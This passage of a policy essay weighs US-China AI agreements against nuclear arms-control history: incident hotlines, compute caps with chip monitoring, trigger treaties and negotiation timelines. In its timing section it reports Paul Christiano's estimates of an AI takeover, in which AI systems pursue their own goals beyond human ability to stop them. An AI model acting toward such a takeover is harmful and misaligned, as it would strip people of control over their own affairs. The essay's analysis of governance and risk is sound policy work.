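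MacCarthy and Schonander accept that the dialogue might eventually cover "red lines", or forbidden uses, once the two sides trust each other more, but they say the parties should not aim for a binding treaty or even shared norms. This is a cautious version of the stepping-stone reading, since it allows for a next step but does not plan one. They quote two people who want more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo hopes for a crisis mechanism with red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyberattacks and military escalation.

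The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, is more wary. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, supports talks but warns that they can "drift into binding constraints". It cites Japan, which left the naval treaties after its rivals had spent years planning their fleets around the limits, and the Soviet Union, which signed the Biological Weapons Convention while secretly building a huge weapons programme. R Street argues that AI is especially vulnerable to both kinds of betrayal because it has no measure equivalent to naval tonnage, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same as one that breaks it.

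R Street therefore accepts the stepping-stone reading and treats it as a reason for caution. Some opponents of the 1974 cap on underground tests likewise feared that it would lead to a total ban. R Street has good reason to value the Cold War hotline for crisis communication and not for producing treaties. Its example of the biological weapons convention is less convincing as an argument against signing anything. That convention had no inspectors, unlike the later chemical weapons treaty, so the example could equally be an argument for verification.

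### Weak rules as a beginning

Some campaigners want a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task, but also support far weaker national rules. They reason that regulators would need to know which companies can build advanced AI to enforce a ban, and that they would start to learn this from modest reporting rules. Published safety tests and whistleblower protections could also reveal alarming behaviour in time for governments to react.

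The same campaigners worry that politicians may become less willing to pass new rules once some are in place, which is a version of the safety-valve reading. They also worry about spending time on a minor law that they could have spent on a major one. This second risk is small if no stronger law is on offer, since a group that mostly campaigns for a ban loses little by endorsing a weak bill.

### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

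The most detailed proposal for a deeper limit comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that believes superintelligence is likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of a treaty that the United States and China would lead.

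The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and would require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low enough that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations. Inspectors would concentrate on chips, because advanced training needs thousands of expensive, specialised ones. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The parties would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable.

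A country could leave on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests, wording that goes back to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty. Unlike a country leaving that treaty, it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. If it then tried to build superintelligence, the other parties could respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

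Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the will to sign this. They list measures that governments could take now, including AI hotlines between Washington and Beijing, research on chips that can report what they are doing, and tracking where chips go. They also describe six stages:

1. The two leaders declare some uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI. Both countries start tracking chips.
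2. Senior AI and cybersecurity officials get secure communication channels. The governments exchange yearly confidential reports on their most consequential systems and data centres, and give notice of very large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them.
4. The full treaty takes effect.
5. Researchers use the time to work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world develops it with safeguards.

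This plan follows the stepping-stone reading, though the paper calls it a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The AI incident channel resembles one item from the second stage, but the governments have announced neither the first stage's promise on cyberattacks nor its joint tracking of chips. The stages also have no dates, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the scenario as a programme, because promises of further talks in earlier treaties made little difference without a deadline.

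### A treaty with a trigger

A modest agreement can also become a strict one if the first treaty includes a stricter limit that test results can activate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier plans and proposes this approach. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would have to supervise any training that used more than a set amount of computation. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, its government would have to ensure that development paused.

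This design answers part of the safety-valve objection. The test ban's supporters needed a new campaign, a new negotiation and a new Senate vote to stop underground tests, whereas a treaty with a trigger would already contain the next limit. But the trigger would depend on tests that are not yet reliable. Scholefield and colleagues cite the British institute's statement that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. They also note that institutes may be able to examine the most sensitive parts of a model only in their own country. The United States and China might therefore each decide whether their own models were too dangerous, which would give neither much assurance about the other's.

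In their review, the legal scholars Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos also make a useful suggestion about broad "framework" treaties, which set general aims and leave the details for later. They recommend that such a treaty list the planned follow-up agreements and give a timetable for negotiating each one. The Vienna Convention came with a target year for controls on CFCs, but the Limited Test Ban Treaty had no similar target for further agreements.

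### Limits first, exit conditions later

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers how a cap on training computation should end. The Vienna Convention let governments study the ozone problem before they limited anything. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that, and would impose the restrictions immediately, leaving only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose those conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

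This changes who needs the next agreement. After 1963, anyone who wanted further limits had to persuade three governments that were free to go on testing. Under Finke's plan, developers who wanted to train larger models before the five years were up would have to show that doing so was safe. As the end date approached, the advantage would shift to the cap's opponents, because a government could refuse to extend it. The NPT's expiry date gave the non-nuclear states leverage in 1995 because the nuclear powers wanted the treaty to continue. An end date on an AI cap would help the cap's supporters only if the leading AI powers still wanted the cap.

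Finke would let a country leave on four months' notice, while the draft by Scher and colleagues requires twelve months. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months, so members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. An easier exit should make governments more willing to join, but it also gives each government less assurance that the others will stay.

### Is there a harm like fallout?

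The Limited Test Ban Treaty could act as a safety valve because it reduced radioactive fallout, the part of the danger that reached people's homes. None of the US-China understandings on AI does anything comparable, because none addresses the harms most Americans notice, such as job losses.

AI incidents may be the closest equivalent to fallout. When a model breaks into a hospital's computers, people can understand what went wrong even if they know nothing about how companies train AI. An agreement that prevented such incidents would be worth having, but it could also remove the most persuasive evidence that more capable models are dangerous.

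A confidential channel could have a similar effect without preventing anything. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wants the two governments to be able to alert each other quickly when something goes seriously wrong with one of their own models, according to EconoTimes. Neither government has promised to tell the public about such warnings. If both want their AI companies to keep growing, they might find it convenient to stay quiet, as the superpowers did about leaks from underground tests. There is no evidence that they have agreed to this, but nothing they have published rules it out.

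Scholefield and colleagues suspect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want to require companies to report AI incidents and allow citizens to report them too. A rule requiring public incident reports could make the danger from AI more visible even though it would limit nothing, whereas the test ban made the remaining nuclear danger harder to see. Campaigners who fear a safety valve therefore have much less reason to oppose a rule of this kind.

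### What would play the part of underground testing?

The AI equivalent of underground testing depends on what an agreement restricts. A rule on releasing models to the public would leave companies free to build stronger ones and use them internally. A rule on military use would leave training and civilian use unrestricted. The pledge on human involvement in military action, for example, does nothing to slow the competition for AI supremacy. Bessent said that this competition would not affect the pledge, AsiaOne reported.

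The governments have also kept US controls on chip exports, the main tool of that competition, out of the talks. The United States left them out when it proposed the alert system in September, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended this separation, and it probably made agreement easier, but it also means that the dialogue does not cover the measure that currently restricts China's AI development the most.

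A cap on training computation would address the central danger much more directly, but on its own it would not restrict research that makes each operation more useful. Finke stresses this, as do Scher and colleagues, who use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a developer could stay under the cap of 10²⁴ operations and build a model that would have needed 27 times as many at the start (3 × 3 × 3). If the computation needed fell to a sixth each year, which may be closer to the recent pace, the model would have needed 216 times as many.

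The same arithmetic applies to the chips that inspectors have to watch. The limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and about two after two years to keep catching the same level of danger. After three years, a single H100 would exceed it. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well, though they admit that such restrictions are normally a bad idea.

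The 1972 freeze on missile launchers did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. Similarly, a cap on the computing operations used in training would limit something inspectors can count, but developers could still get more capability from each operation. The cap would still usefully slow progress that depends on ever larger training runs. But people could easily mistake it for a pause, which makes it more likely to satisfy the public than a hotline between two governments.

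The concessions made to win support for an agreement also matter, as Kennedy's promises to the Joint Chiefs showed. There is no sign of a similar bargain over the AI incident channel, which places almost no burden on the companies. A real cap would burden them more, and governments might try to win their support with public money for algorithmic research or exemptions for military projects. Such a deal could make the next limit harder to reach even if both sides complied with the first one.

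### Would a narrow deal build verification?

The AI incident channel won't provide a way to check compliance, because it sets no limits to comply with. It could still help a little, because officials would have to agree on what counts as an incident in order to use it, and each side would learn whether the other's warnings were prompt and accurate. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects could teach them more. But neither country would learn from the channel or the exchange where the other keeps its chips or what it is training.

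The second stage in the plan by Scher and colleagues is more promising because it includes reports on the location and capacity of data centres and advance notice of very large training runs. Each side could compare these reports with satellite images and its own intelligence. This would give the two governments some practice in checking each other's statements before either had accepted a limit on training. The 1974 cap on nuclear tests eventually provided similar practice.

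R Street's objection that AI has no equivalent of naval tonnage is partly right, because a model's abilities are harder to measure than a ship's weight. But chips are physical objects, and a few companies make nearly all of the advanced ones. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that verification was a dominant theme. One of those works, by Mauricio Baker, concludes that verifying AI treaties might be no harder than verifying nuclear ones if inspectors focus on hardware and researchers prepare the methods in advance.

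Delay could also make an AI limit harder to verify, whereas better seismology strengthened the technical case for a comprehensive test ban after 1963. As chips spread and each one becomes more useful, inspectors will have more places to watch and smaller clusters to find. Scher and colleagues add that governments may start building secret data centres as they recognise what AI is worth to them. Better monitoring devices could offset some of this, but someone has to develop and install them first. If a narrow agreement postponed this work, the delay could therefore do more damage than a similar delay did in the 1960s.

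### The timing argument

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture series in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes this statement and Christiano's definition of a takeover, in which AI systems would pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth, and people would have as little chance of stopping them as one person has of stopping the US military. Geoffrey Hinton, after whom the lectures are named, gave a similarly urgent warning, according to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026).

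Christiano's figures are easy to confuse. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his estimate for the next year. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that he put the three-year risk near 50 per cent if AI companies fail to take proactive steps. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he estimated what AI could do rather than the risk of a takeover, and saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year.

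If Christiano is right, the history of arms control is discouraging. After the Limited Test Ban Treaty, the NPT took five years, the first SALT agreements almost nine, and the first cap on underground tests eleven. Among the other partial agreements, only those on landmines and the ozone layer led to a stricter one within three years. Experts at the United Nations have until late 2028 just to write a text on autonomous weapons. Small agreements that work by slowly building trust would probably lead to deeper limits too late.

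This is a reason to press for stricter limits now, but it does not make them achievable. The United States and China may be no more willing to accept a verified halt than the superpowers were to accept a comprehensive test ban in July 1963. If so, refusing a narrow agreement would gain nothing unless it kept up pressure for a better one. On a short timeline, it makes more sense to judge a small measure by its immediate effects and by whether it prepares for a stricter one than by the trust it might build over a decade.

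Preparation could matter a great deal if a shock changed what governments were willing to do. Hatz describes research showing that, after the atomic bombings of 1945, governments seriously considered handing nuclear technology to an international body. The opening was brief and the plan failed. The ozone talks went better, partly because they had begun before the alarm over the Antarctic ozone hole. Governments that had already used an AI dialogue to define an incident, locate large data centres and draft a cap could make use of a similar alarm, while those that had only exchanged views would have to start from the beginning.

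Christiano recommends a quicker step than a treaty. According to Constantin, he wants AI companies to stop work on better algorithms now. Patel adds that he wants the pause to last until they can protect their models and research from theft. Governments or companies could do this without waiting for China. But Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, so a unilateral pause might allow time for a negotiation but could not replace one.

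Christiano's figures also suggest there is some time for diplomacy. If the one-year and three-year estimates rest on the same assumptions, about four-fifths of the three-year risk falls in the second and third years. A strict agreement that took one year to negotiate and put into effect would therefore still come before most of the risk he expects. But one year would be extremely fast by historical standards. Even the landmine ban took fourteen months to get from Canada's proposal to signature, before it could take effect.

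### Longer timelines and doubts about the nuclear analogy

People who expect slower progress can reply that Christiano's figures are one researcher's judgement and that other experts disagree. Scher and colleagues, who themselves favour urgent action, cite independent forecasts whose median dates for AI that can automate its own research range from 2028 to 2033. The later date would give governments roughly seven years, which is longer than the gap between the test ban and the NPT, so technical talks could have time to produce results.

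Acting early also has risks. A cap based on a poor measure of danger could hold back useful AI while missing dangerous systems. Governments might find it difficult to replace, because both sides would have built their plans around it, as navies did with "treaty cruisers". MacCarthy and Schonander argue for patience on more political grounds, saying that the two countries do not yet have the minimum trust needed to discuss red lines. A failed negotiation over strict limits could end the modest exchange they already have.

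These replies are reasonable, but they assume that dangerous models are still many years away. Waiting would be harmless if governments could be confident of having ten years, but Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once someone has trained such a model, governments would have to control its use as well as further training, which would require more intrusive checks. This uncertainty is a good reason to start the slow parts of verification early, even for people who think Christiano is wrong about the next three years.

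A different reply is that nuclear history offers few lessons for AI. Hatz lists the usual objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is hard to detect, private companies lead AI development, and governments lack the shared view of the risk that they had after Hiroshima. AI also changes so quickly that the most relevant comparison might change before researchers finish studying the last one.

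These differences matter most for numbers and institutions. SALT took nine years, but an AI agreement need not, and an inspectorate designed for uranium may not suit software. Hatz argues that the analogy can still help describe strategic problems and show what will not work. If AI is too different from nuclear weapons for the test ban to serve as a warning, the NPT cannot serve as encouragement either. People who favour small steps would then need other evidence that those steps lead to larger agreements.

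### Four AI measures compared

The table applies the four points to measures that governments have adopted, started to negotiate or received as proposals. Its entries are the author's reasoning, not findings from the sources.

| Measure | Visible harm it could remove | What it would leave open | Verification it would build | Prospects within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI incident channel | None directly, but it could help keep incidents quiet | All development and use of AI | Little beyond contacts and a shared definition of an incident | Could work within months, but no limit is planned to follow |
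| Human involvement in military action | Little, since the public cannot see who makes a decision | Choice of targets by machines after a human approves the operation | None, and outsiders could hardly check it | Clearer wording is possible, wider limits less likely |
| Rules on autonomous weapons | Attacks by machines that nobody controls | AI advice to commanders, and more capable general models | Some for hardware, little for software that armies can change | A text by late 2028, with binding force uncertain |
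| Verified cap on training compute | Little, since existing models cause most visible harm | Better algorithms, unless the parties also restrict research | The most, through chip tracking and inspections | Very hard to agree in time, and weaker each year without research limits |

The incident channel is unlikely to be much of a safety valve, because it removes no harm that people notice and few would mistake it for a limit on AI. It is also a poor stepping stone as it stands. Adding advance notice of very large training runs would improve it more than further general talks would, because each side could then check the other's statements.

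Rules on autonomous weapons carry a greater risk of false reassurance. "Killer robots" are the easiest form of dangerous AI to picture, so a treaty against them could satisfy many people who worry about AI in general, even though it would do nothing about more capable models. The rules could still save lives in war, just as the test ban reduced people's exposure to radiation.

The compute cap has the strongest case for being a stepping stone because its inspectors would build much of the system that any stricter limit would need. It could also become the most misleading of the four if governments left research out of the cap but announced that they had paused AI. A cap would be safer with a published schedule for lowering the threshold and a set date for negotiating limits on research, so that neither step depended on continued public alarm.
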